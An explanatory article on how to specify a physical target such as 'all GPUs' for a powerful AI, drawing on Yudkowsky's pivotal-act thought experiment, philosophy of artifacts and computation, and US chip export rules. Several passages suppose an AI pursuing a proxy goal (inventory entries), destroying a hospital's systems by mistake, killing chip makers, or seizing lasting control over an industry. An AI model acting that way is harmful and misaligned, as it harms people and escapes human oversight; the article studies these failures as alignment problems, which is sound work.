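# Specifying a Physical Target Such as "All GPUs" in an AI's World Model

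## The GPU example and what it takes to specify a target

Specifying a physical target means telling an AI which things in the world an instruction covers, so that it acts on all of them and nothing else. The example here is the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which companies train and run most large AI systems. Most people who hear "every GPU in the world" have a fair idea of what to look for and can ask about unclear cases. An AI has to decide from those few words whether each object it meets is a GPU, including chips in data centres, chips in games consoles and chips that nobody has designed yet.

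The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It is narrower than the problem of giving an AI good values. A GPU is a manufactured object with a data sheet, and people can say what one is without settling any moral question. GPUs are therefore a convenient case for studying reference alone, meaning how a word in an instruction comes to refer to the right things.

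### Where the example comes from

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which explains why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone if developers continue with present methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. He argues that whoever first has a powerful and safe AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example is an AI that melts or burns all the world's GPUs.

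Yudkowsky uses the GPU example to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks how each one would help to align a system capable of shutting down every GPU on Earth. In his experience, many proposals fail this test because the system they describe is either too weak to shut down the GPUs or strong enough but no longer easy to align.

Yudkowsky does not recommend the act. In a 2021 online discussion he called it unrealistic and said he had in mind a different act, which he did not name, that would be easier to align. The essay explains the difficulty in more detail: the AI's machines would have to find GPUs in a very complicated open environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to get right. The act is a thought experiment, and Chris van Merwijk, who debated it at length in the comments on the essay, reminded readers that neither side was proposing to do it.

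In 2021, Yudkowsky described machines that people would "use (only) to melt all GPUs". The word "only" is important for specification because it adds a separate requirement from "all". An AI fails to meet "all" if it leaves out a real GPU (a false negative), and fails to meet "only" if it counts something else as a GPU (a false positive). Yudkowsky's list of things to avoid harming included people and vital infrastructure, so a false positive could be far worse than a missed GPU.

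Two further points in Yudkowsky's essay make the specification more important. First, he writes that nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because whatever drives the one will drive the other. By the same reasoning, an AI that can find and act on GPUs anywhere can find and act on much else, so the instruction has to confine it to the target, because its abilities will not. Second, he argues that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at such a task, because other people would notice the first. Developers could rehearse parts of it in safe settings, but they could test the definition against the full variety of the world's hardware only when the AI was already acting on that hardware.

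### GPUs, CPUs and TPUs

Much of the argument about the example depends on differences between chips. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs. It has fairly few cores, but they are powerful and can each work quickly through long and varied sequences of instructions.

A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to draw images, since a screen has millions of points and each requires a similar calculation. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI, also rely on this kind of work. Training one is mostly multiplying big grids of numbers, which a GPU does much faster than a CPU.

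The tensor processing unit, or TPU, is Google's chip for neural networks. It is designed to multiply grids of numbers and leaves out graphics functions. GPUs and TPUs are both accelerators, the general term for chips used in AI that are built to do many arithmetic operations in parallel.

The word "GPU" therefore describes a chip by its history in graphics, while the example is about AI. Nvidia's H100, one of the best-known AI chips, is a GPU even though it has no socket for a monitor. The category also has borderline cases, such as phone chips that put a CPU and a GPU on one piece of silicon.

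### How would the machines know?

Readers of the 2021 discussion quickly saw the difficulty. One asked whether the plan was to destroy every computer above some speed, say 10¹⁵ operations per second, and if so, how the machines would know what a "computer" is. The reader also asked about computing spread over many small machines, none of which need be fast. SETI@home, for example, used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. The reader then restated the task as destroying anything above the speed limit "except humans, of course". The exception has a serious point, since some estimates of the brain's computing power fall in that range.

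Another participant pointed out two ways to evade the target. People could build AI on CPUs, which can do much of the same work, or chip designers could study which features the machines used to tell permitted CPUs from forbidden GPUs and then produce an accelerator without those features. The participant thought a definition that could withstand such countermoves might have to include many more of the chips now in use. People use those chips to run supply chains and do much other work, so each widening of the target slows AI further and damages the economy more.

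The CPU question came up again in 2022, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. A reader, snimu, argued that destroying GPUs would only stall AI, because CPUs and AI algorithms both keep improving. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, estimated in reply that a GPU was about 20 times better than a CPU for this purpose, and assumed that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance halves every 16 months. Making up a factor of 20 takes between four and five halvings, and five halvings take 80 months, a little under seven years.

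Branwen thought the real delay would be longer, "more like decades". The 16-month trend came from an industry that had GPUs, and it partly reflected better software that researchers found by running many experiments on them. With CPUs alone, they would run fewer experiments and learn more slowly. He granted that someone might eventually build an AGI on "hardware which doesn't violate the first AGI's definition of 'GPU'", but only at great expense, and presumably only if they knew of the loophole. He thought the worry had almost no practical importance.

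This is a reasonable answer to the question about CPUs, although the figures are informal and date from 2022. It does not answer the 2021 point about redesigned accelerators. At the start of the exchange, snimu had said that "GPU" would mean "GPU / AI accelerator", which included TPUs and similar chips in the target but left its exact boundary undiscussed. If the AI's definition missed some redesigned accelerator, developers who switched to it would lose much less than a factor of 20. If that chip were half as good as a GPU, they would be set back by one halving, or 16 months by Branwen's rule. How long the act delays AI development therefore depends heavily on how well the target is specified.

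### A target that moves

Not everyone in these discussions had the same target in mind. In 2021 Yudkowsky also described a version in which the machines melt GPU farms (large installations of GPUs) and prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That version spares the single GPU in a home computer. It also covers systems that have not been built yet, while the phrase "all GPUs" does not specify whether future GPUs are included.

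In 2022, readers were again confused about whether the example covered future hardware. An anonymous commenter on the essay asked why burning all GPUs would do more than delay matters. The commenter argued that the AI would also have to deal with GPUs made later, any other hardware powerful enough to run an AGI, and better algorithms that let weaker hardware run one. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that the example basically entailed all this, and agreed that this was harder. Van Merwijk, who had at first taken the example for a one-off event, came to think that "melt the GPUs" was a very bad description of the act. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, reported that even well-informed people had misread the phrase, and asked those who used it to add a sentence or two of explanation.

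The wordings differ in what they cover, as three kinds of system make clear:

| Wording of the target | Home computer with one GPU | Cluster of TPUs | Large farm of CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | Covered | Not covered, read literally | Not covered |
| GPU farms, and new systems with more than one networked GPU | Not covered | Not covered, read literally | Not covered |
| All GPUs and other AI accelerators | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
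| Every computer above 10¹⁵ operations per second | Depends on the card and the way of counting | Covered | Covered, if the farm counts as one computer |

Unlike the others, the networked version also makes membership in the target depend on what a GPU is connected to, so an AI could examine every transistor in the chip and still not know whether it belongs.

### World model, ontology and goal

The difficulties so far have been with the words people use with one another. An AI adds another, because it acts on its own internal picture of the world.

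A world model is an AI's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will happen. In an exchange with Logan Zoellner (*All of Logan Zoellner's Comments + Replies*), Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, describes how such a model learns. The system predicts its next sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. It will form a concept of "GPU", or something near it, without anyone entering one by hand, if that helps it to predict.

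A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world. One AI might describe a server room much as an engineer would, in terms of servers, circuit boards and chips. Another might describe the same room as a pattern of materials, electric currents and heat. Both could predict accurately what will happen in the room, but only the first has an item that the word "GPU" obviously fits. In the second, someone would have to work out which patterns of current and material amount to a GPU. The same problem arises in an older puzzle about an AI told to make diamond.

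Here, an AI's goal means the standard by which it ranks the outcomes its world model predicts, and its choices steer towards the outcomes that rank highest. An AI can correctly predict which objects people call GPUs even if its goal refers to something else.

### Where a specification can fail

Four steps connect what people want to what the AI does. People turn their purpose into a definition, the AI forms a concept to match the definition, developers attach a goal to that concept, and the AI acts on the goal.

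Errors in turning a purpose into a definition happen before any AI is involved. Suppose someone wants to stop the training of dangerous AI and defines the target as "GPU". A laboratory training such AI on TPUs would be unaffected, while the owner of a gaming computer would lose a graphics card. The AI applying the definition may have followed it exactly, so improving that AI would not help.

Even when the definition is sound, the AI can learn a different concept. If every example it saw was a plug-in card with fans, its concept may be closer to "card with fans" than to "GPU". It will then miss the same chip mounted on a server board under a liquid-cooled plate.

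Byrnes uses the human brain to explain the step from concept to goal. People care about abstract things, such as their children having rich and fulfilling lives. But genes must specify the brain's loss functions, the internal scores that guide its learning, and Byrnes claims that this hard-wired circuitry cannot straightforwardly refer to a complicated concept that the brain only learns later. A programmer faces the same problem when writing a training score for an AI that has not yet learned what a GPU is. The programmer might settle for counting inventory entries that read "GPU removed", and the AI would keep steering towards those entries even after learning exactly what a GPU is.

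Yudkowsky argues more broadly from evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that do not explicitly pursue this. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who comments as TurnTrout, replied that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Byrnes's point rests on the order of events, in which the score comes before the concept, so it does not need the analogy. Developers can now partly reverse that order by training a model on large amounts of text before they begin to shape its goals. The model then already has some concept of a GPU, but developers still have to point to the right concept and check that the goal has attached to it.

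Finally, an AI with the right goal can still act wrongly. It may find a sealed cabinet that draws a lot of power, judge that the cabinet probably holds GPUs, and destroy what turns out to be a hospital's records system. Or it may take the goal to an extreme, like the AI snimu imagined, which prevents future GPUs by killing the people who would make them.

The same visible mistake can come from any of the four steps. Suppose a cluster of Google's TPUs is still running after the AI has finished. The definition may have covered only GPUs. It may have covered all accelerators, but the AI's concept of an accelerator did not include TPUs. The AI may have recognised the TPUs but pursued a goal tied to inventory entries, or it may have had the right goal and never looked inside the building. A better definition would fix only the first fault, and someone who saw only the running cluster could not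 tell which fault had occurred.

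## Deciding what should count as a GPU

Before writing a definition, someone has to decide whether a thing counts as a GPU because of what it consists of, what it can do, what its makers built it for or what people use it for. An H100 training a language model in a data centre is a GPU by all four criteria. Some other hardware meets only some of them, and a person who has not chosen between the criteria cannot say whether the AI has made a mistake in classifying it.

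What counts as a GPU depends on the purpose. The purpose here, as in Yudkowsky's example, is to stop people from building dangerous AI, so "GPU" stands for accelerators in general.

### Four criteria

Physical structure, such as the H100's many parallel arithmetic units, stays the same whoever owns the chip, and an AI could check it without asking anybody. But it is hard to decide how specific the description should be. One that follows the H100's layout excludes other companies' chips, while a looser one, such as "many identical arithmetic units on one piece of silicon", also covers part of most modern phones. Any description in terms of electronic arithmetic also excludes optical chips, which can run neural networks by passing light through tiny channels to multiply numbers.

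Under a capacity criterion, a chip counts as a GPU if it is good enough at the arithmetic, whatever its layout. This fits the purpose well, because it covers any optical chip or redesigned accelerator that meets that standard. But it handles faulty devices badly. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, a paper on how artifacts differ from natural things, points out that if actual capacities decided the matter, a broken screwdriver would not be a screwdriver, and a wok-shaped metal snow sledge would be a wok. Similarly, an H100 with a burnt-out power circuit would not be a GPU, even if a technician could repair it within a day.

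The capacity criterion also covers too many devices unless it sets a numerical threshold for speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that modern digital computers are universal, meaning each can compute whatever any other can if it has enough time and memory. An old laptop could therefore do every calculation that an H100 does, only more slowly.

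The criterion could instead be the makers' purpose, which would cover both the broken screwdriver, made for driving screws, and the burnt-out H100, made for arithmetic. It would also exclude a hospital's ordinary servers, however fast they are. But it misses hardware that people put to a new use. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the present boom in neural networks, on two Nvidia cards made for playing games. An AI looking for devices "made for AI" would have missed those cards. Thomasson also objects that a chair built only for show is still a chair, even if its maker never wants anyone to sit on it. Accelerators made purely as collectors' items would likewise still be accelerators.

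Philosophers also disagree about whose purpose gives a thing its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact* contrasts two accounts. For Karen Neander, an object gains a function as soon as someone picks it out for some effect, as when a person hammers in a nail with the heel of a shoe. The Toronto gaming cards would therefore have become AI devices when the researchers chose them. For Ruth Millikan, an artifact normally gets its function from the reason people reproduced its predecessors, so the cards would have remained gaming devices. If Nvidia had then kept making the same card because AI laboratories were buying it, later copies could have had AI as a function.

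Neander's account brings the makers' purpose close to the last criterion, actual use. The case for this criterion is that a chip contributes to dangerous AI only when somebody runs AI on it. It excludes a teenager's gaming computer and includes hardware that people have repurposed. In 2010, for example, the US Air Force linked more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles into a supercomputer. But use can change from hour to hour. The same GPU may train a model overnight and render a film in the morning, and a new GPU in a warehouse has no use yet. An owner who heard that the AI was coming could also remove a cluster from the target by switching it off until the danger had passed.

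### Why a sample works better for gold

A designer could avoid the choice by showing the AI an H100 and telling it to act on "this and everything else of the same kind". People have long referred to gold in much this way.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the idea in the 1970s, in work on natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature and that scientists discover. In their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples that people call gold. That nature is an atomic structure, which Guengoer (2023) gives as an example of an essence that researchers can discover. People talked successfully about gold for thousands of years without knowing about atoms. They could do so even while wrong about almost everything that makes it gold, because its atomic structure already determined what counted as gold.

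Thomasson argues that this account is incomplete for artifacts, because their makers' ideas help to create the kind. On her view, a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if it results from a largely successful intention to make something of that kind. The maker must also have a real idea of what such a thing is, beyond wanting to make "one of these", and this idea must largely match that of some earlier makers, if there were any. She borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which a madman makes a tiny pile of dirt and declares it a chair.

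By Thomasson's condition, Google's TPU is not a GPU, however similar its arithmetic is to a GPU's, because its engineers did not intend to make a graphics processor. It can still be an accelerator, which is what they meant to build.

Samples still have some value. Thomasson allows that a person who has no idea what a toaster is can refer to "whatever is of the same artifactual kind as these", because the makers of toasters have already established the kind. An AI could rely on the chip industry in the same way. But an H100 is also an Nvidia product, a GPU, an accelerator and a computer chip, and its makers had all of these kinds in mind. The words "same device" don't identify which kind is meant, whereas "same substance" is usually enough for a sample of gold, even though gold is also a metal and an element. Thomasson notes that a tailor may sort jackets into several dozen kinds where most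 customers see only one.

Makers' ideas of what they are making also change over time. Early adding machines developed by small steps into computers, yet people now count the two as different kinds of machine. GPUs have similarly moved from drawing pictures towards AI. Thomasson's condition does not specify how much a kind can change before it becomes a different kind, and she calls where to draw the line "a relatively boring issue". That may be fair in metaphysics, but an AI that must act on all GPUs and nothing else needs to know where the line is.

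GPUs differ from gold only in degree. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Putnam's remark that importance is relative to interests, and add that cooks group tomatoes with lettuce while biologists group them with oranges. Most people are content to defer to chemists about gold, but it is less clear who should decide what counts as a GPU, because gamers, AI laboratories and export officials have good reasons to sort the same chips differently.

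### Cases that nobody foresaw

Choosing a criterion does not settle every case in advance. One reason is "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the facts nor how people have used the word determines whether it applies. Waismann imagined an animal that seems to be a cat but grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

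He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, and people can make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. No such agreement can remove open texture, because people do not know in what respect the next case will be doubtful. Likewise, a minimum speed for accelerators would settle only the cases that differ in speed.

Shapiro and Roberts repeat an example from Simon Blackburn that also fits AI hardware. The word "mother" caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually brought it up. Once technology allowed different women to do these things, it became pointless to ask which was the "real" mother. The GPUs of the 2010s could draw graphics, train a neural network and run the trained network. The TPU does not draw graphics. The chip company Taalas builds a particular model's weights (the numbers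 learned in training) into the circuits, so the chip runs that model very fast but cannot train another. People who had used "AI chip" for hardware that could both train and run networks had no reason to decide which ability mattered.

Speakers can respond to such a case by deciding whether the word applies, letting it have two meanings, or coining new words, such as "training chip" and "inference chip" (inference means running a trained model). This can take years, so an AI that encounters the new chip during its task needs a rule for such cases or someone to ask.

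The AI also needs to know whether it is unsure about the facts or about what "GPU" means. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. If the AI does not know what is inside a sealed cabinet, it can look, but further inspection will not help if it already knows everything about the Taalas chip and still cannot tell whether the chip counts.

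Lawyers have long dealt with both difficulties. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that every general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic cannot settle these cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them.

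He also described a bad way of deciding, which is to pick some features of a standard case and treat them as the definition. Suppose a judge defines a vehicle as something that normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. Then an electric toy car counts, but bicycles and aeroplanes do not. Ordinary cars have these features, but the judge chose them without asking what the rule was for. A list of features copied from the H100 would have the same flaw.

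The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. He asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller took Hart to be saying that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core. By that standard the truck is clearly a vehicle, although the people who wrote the rule were probably not thinking of memorials. A working H100 on display in a museum raises the same question, because it is a GPU by any ordinary standard but is not being used to train anything.

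The AI should not go by the purpose of the instruction alone, because a purpose such as "prevent dangerous AI" extends well beyond hardware, to software and the people who write it. A fixed list of features is crude, but it does not expand the target in this way. Hart mentions a compromise from criminal law, where judges may think it fairer to give a word the meaning that would occur to an ordinary person, even if the law then achieves less. The US Supreme Court did this in 1931, when it held that a law against transporting stolen vehicles did not cover an aeroplane. Similarly, an AI that can destroy things could use the purpose only to remove doubtful cases from the target, never to add them. This would produce more false negatives, including some accelerators of new design.

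### Widening the target to computing devices

Another way to deal with new designs is to choose a broader target. If AI can run on CPUs, light or living cells, the instruction could cover every computing device. It would then have to define computing, and some philosophers have argued that almost everything computes.

A simple version of their argument uses a rock in the morning sun. The rock warms one degree at a time, through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as "0", and T+1 and T+3 as "1", the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, like a circuit that flips its output at every step.

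Putnam generalised this in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the reasoning. Radiation from outside keeps changing any ordinary object, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can label its states over seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇. For a program that alternates between two states, A and B, we can define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The object then passes through ABABABA, as the program requires. The same method works for any program that has a finite number of states and takes no input.

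John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), arguing that observers assign computation to things and that it is not a physical feature of them. He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program. Engineers define a carburettor by its physical effects, he argued, so nobody thinks of making one out of pigeons. But a computer is anything whose states someone can label as 0s and 1s, so trained pigeons could in principle serve as one.

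If everything computes, "all computing devices and nothing else" means everything, and the word "only" no longer protects anything.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's object merely happens to pass through the right states. A machine that runs a program must do so reliably, and must be able to behave correctly from states it never actually entered. Chalmers finds this condition still too easy to meet, because any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it meets it for every program without inputs. If the object has a dial and keeps a record of every input, it also meets the condition for programs that take inputs. Chalmers therefore adds a requirement about parts. A program's state usually has many components that affect one another, and the object must have a separate region for each component, with the same pattern of cause and effect between the regions. Very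 few objects meet this requirement for a complex program.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that over a limited time every open physical system reproduces the sequence of states that a program goes through in a particular run. This may matter for theories of the mind, which Chalmers and Bishop were arguing about, but it has little bearing on accelerators. Training a model requires a machine that responds correctly to new data, and a rock that matches the record of one past run cannot do that. *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, a short post, objects more bluntly that nobody has ever shown how a rock could do a useful calculation.

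Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, excludes rocks in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, and that its own function is to process something according to rules that could apply equally well in another material. A rock has no parts with functions, so it does not compute, whereas Chalmers's approach still allows it some trivial computation. Piccinini can also explain errors, because on his view a faulty GPU that gives a wrong answer has miscomputed rather than correctly computed something else. In 2024, he and Neal Anderson added a test for false matches. Someone who knows a system's physical state should be able to tell no more about the course of the computation than someone who knows only its computational state. The warming rock fails this test because its exact temperature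 shows whether it is at the first "0" or the second, while the label "0" does not.

Searle accepted that a tighter definition could probably exclude his wall, but thought that computation would still depend on an observer. Even if he is right, the target can still be specified. Whether a piece of paper is money also depends on people, and an AI can find out what people treat as money, though it would have to study the people as well as the paper.

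"Computing device" can therefore have a usable meaning, but it covers far too much for this purpose, because the chips in washing machines, cars and hospital pumps all compute. Narrowing it to "AI computing device" means choosing again whether to define the device by its structure, its capacity, its makers' purpose or its use.

### Whether the target includes brains

The exception for humans that a reader proposed in 2021 is necessary only if the definition would otherwise include people.

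Most accounts of computation would include brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both brains and computers as physical systems that compute. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that things compute partly because their states represent something. He counts laptops, smartphones and nervous systems as computing, but not rocks, stomachs or hurricanes. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) also denies that rocks compute but allows for biological, analog and wave-based computers. Searle would disagree about the brain, but by his reasoning an H100 wouldn't compute apart from the people who interpret it either. Nobody in this debate offers a definition of computing that includes accelerators and reliably leaves out brains.

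The word "device" works better because a device is an artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard philosophical definition of an artifact as something that someone intentionally made, by modifying materials, for a purpose. Brains grow without anyone designing them, so "artifacts that compute" excludes them by definition. It also excludes the brains of crows and whales, which "except humans" would still count.

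The principle has borderline cases. One is guide dogs, which people breed and train partly for what their brains can do. The anthropologist Dan Sperber describes domesticated plants and animals as biological artifacts, with cultural functions as well as natural ones. Cultured neurons are a harder case. The CL1, which the Australian company Cortical Labs announced in 2025, contains living human neurons on a silicon chip that sends them signals and reads their responses. People made it intentionally, for computing, so the principle includes it, but an exception for "humans" might or might not apply to a dish of human cells.

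Because a mistake could harm people, it makes sense to define the target by a principle that excludes brains and to add a separate rule that forbids harming people, whatever the definition implies. The rule is needed even if the definition is correct, since a person may have an implanted chip that really does belong to the target.

### Ten devices under four criteria

The table applies each criterion to real hardware from 2025 and 2026 where examples exist. "Structure" means many electronic arithmetic units working in parallel on one chip. "Capacity" means being able to train or run large AI models at a useful speed, wherever one sets the threshold. The last two columns show whether the makers built the device for AI and whether people use it for AI now.

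| Device | Structure | Capacity | Made for AI | Used for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU (Google Ironwood) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Games console (PlayStation 5) | Yes, in its GPU | Weak alone, more in a cluster | No | Rarely |
| Phone chip (Apple A19 Pro) | Yes, in part of the chip | Small models only | In part | Now and then |
| CPU with matrix units (Intel Xeon 6) | In part | Yes, but slowly | In part | Depends on the owner |
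| Wafer-scale chip (Cerebras WSE-3) | Yes, if a whole wafer is one chip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip with a model's weights built in (Taalas HC1) | Doubtful | Runs one model, trains none | Yes | Yes |
| Optical chip (Q.ANT's processor) | No | Limited so far | Yes | Mostly in trials |
| Cultured neurons (Cortical Labs CL1) | No | No | For computing, not for large models | In experiments |
| Broken GPU (H100 with a burnt-out circuit) | Yes | Not until repaired | Yes | No |
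| Unbuilt design (Nvidia's Feynman, planned for 2028) | Nothing to inspect yet | Not yet | Yes | No |

Only the TPU and the wafer-scale chip (a single chip the size of a dinner plate) meet every criterion, and neither is a GPU.

Intel added circuits for multiplying grids of numbers to the Xeon, a general-purpose CPU, so that a company's ordinary servers could also do some AI work. A definition that includes every chip with such circuits would cover servers that run payrolls and hospital records. But excluding all such CPUs would let a determined laboratory train AI on a large number of them, though at greater cost.

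Combining criteria changes which devices are misclassified. If a device must both have the capacity and be made for AI, the Xeon is doubtful, and gaming cards and console clusters are excluded. If either is enough, gaming cards and consoles count once they are fast enough, as do many harmless machines. Using capacity alone, with repairable devices included, probably suits the purpose best, because it does not depend on hidden intentions or on what a machine is currently doing. It would still need an exception for machines that do vital work.

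Whether the chip with built-in weights should count depends on the purpose of the instruction. The chip cannot help anyone train a new model, so an instruction to stop training should spare it. But an instruction to stop dangerous AI from running should cover it if the model in its circuits is dangerous. The word "accelerator" allows both readings, and only the person giving the instruction can say which they meant.

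### What "all" leaves open

A specification of "all GPUs" needs a place and a time as well as a definition of a GPU. It is unclear whether "in the world" includes orbit, where the company Starcloud put an H100 in November 2025. There are also GPUs on submarines and in the bags of people on planes, where acting on them could endanger lives. The most awkward case may be the accelerators that the AI itself presumably runs on. If "all" includes them, the AI has to leave them until last, and then no working system remains to deal with anything it missed. If "all" excludes them, the instruction has an unstated exception, which might spare the largest cluster in the world.

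"All GPUs" can mean at least three things, depending on the time it covers. It could mean the GPUs that exist when someone gives the instruction, which is a fixed list in principle. It could mean those that exist at any moment while the AI is working, including chips that leave the factory that week. Or it could mean every GPU that anyone ever makes. The AI can finish the task on the first two readings but not on the third, which requires it to either keep watch indefinitely or prevent people from making more. Bensinger thought the example basically entailed this third reading, which makes "melt all GPUs" a form of permanent control over an industry.

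For future devices, we have to decide when something becomes a GPU as well as how far into the future the instruction extends. Nvidia's Feynman is still a plan, so an instruction about GPUs does not cover it yet. The instruction will cover the chips once they exist, if it extends that far. Factories take months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips, and at some point in that process the wafer becomes something that counts. By Thomasson's condition, this happens when the makers' intention has largely succeeded, which doesn't settle the exact week.

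The meaning of "accelerator" may also change between the time the instruction is given and the time the AI acts on it. An instruction given in 2026 could cover whatever fits the 2026 definition, or whatever chip makers call an accelerator when the AI finds it. The 2026 definition may miss new designs, while using chip makers' current labels gives them some control over the target, since a company could stop calling its products accelerators. Defining the target by capacity avoids this particular problem, because renaming a chip does not change what it can do.

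## Writing a measurable definition

Defining GPUs by capacity requires choosing what to measure and where to set the limit. The US government has done this in detail for the export restrictions it has placed on advanced chips since 2022, and MIRI has done it for a draft treaty that would put large groups of AI chips under international supervision. Both definitions rely on people to apply them and officials to settle doubts, so neither could simply serve as an AI's instructions. But chip makers have designed products to fit the US definition and officials have repeatedly rewritten it, and this history shows how a measurable definition of AI hardware works in practice.

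### How to score a chip

The US rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Since 2023, BIS has scored chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can carry out per second at full speed. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Multiplying grids of numbers consists mostly of these steps. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied.

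In practice, TPP is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length. The H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, so its score is almost the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). Without the bit length, the chip's capacity would appear to double whenever its users switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If the scores for different formats differ, the highest one counts.

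This calculation is easy to get wrong because Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", which assume that half of the multiplications involve zeros and can be skipped. The rules use the "dense" speed, with nothing skipped. For 16-bit numbers, the H100's sparse figure is 1,979 and its dense figure is 990. Anyone who mistakes 990 for the sparse figure and halves it will get a score of 7,920, half the correct one.

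TPP is a rough proxy for usefulness in AI. It doesn't measure how much memory a chip has or how fast it can exchange data with other chips. It can also overrate hardware made for other work. A chip for weather simulation that performs 75 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers would score 4,800, although neural networks have little use for that much precision.

### The 2022 limits and the chips that met them

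The first version of the definition, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to reach 4,800, which takes 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory. The second condition left out gaming cards, which lack the fast links that companies use to train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

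The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, only just met both conditions. It scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

BIS tried to cover unfamiliar technology. The rule covered ordinary processors and also any "primitive computational unit", which takes one or more inputs, has "zero or more modifiable weights" and produces one or more outputs. The examples included optical units, artificial neurons and units that communicate in spikes, as nerve cells do. Analog units have no bit length, so BIS told exporters to multiply their speed by 8. The phrase "zero or more" also allows for a unit whose weights are permanently fixed, like those in the Taalas chip.

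To score a chip, BIS took its speed to be the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so no laboratory test was needed. An exporter could look that value up, but an AI that finds an unmarked chip would have to identify the model or estimate its speed in some other way.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in 2023. They were versions of the A100 and H100 with the same AI arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800's arithmetic speed was more than three times the limit, but the chip fell outside the definition because the definition covered only chips that met both the arithmetic and link-speed conditions.

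### Density and purpose in the 2023 rule

A year later, BIS (2023) reported that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. It dropped the condition on links and kept the figure of 4,800, so the new limits covered both the A800 and the H800. (In one reply to public comments in the same document, BIS says it retained the link condition, but the new limits do not contain it.) Commenters had also complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS agreed that the old calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with TPP.

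The new text was simpler but narrower in one respect. It applied to chips with "digital processing units" and omitted the paragraph containing the clause on analog units.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. It is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,840 ÷ 814, or about 19.5. A chip with half the area and half the TPP would have the same density.

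The rule then combined both measures with a question about what the chip was for:

| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centres | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Controlled, upper tier | Controlled, with an easier procedure |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Controlled, upper tier | Not controlled |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Controlled, lower tier | Not controlled |
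| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Controlled, lower tier | Not controlled |

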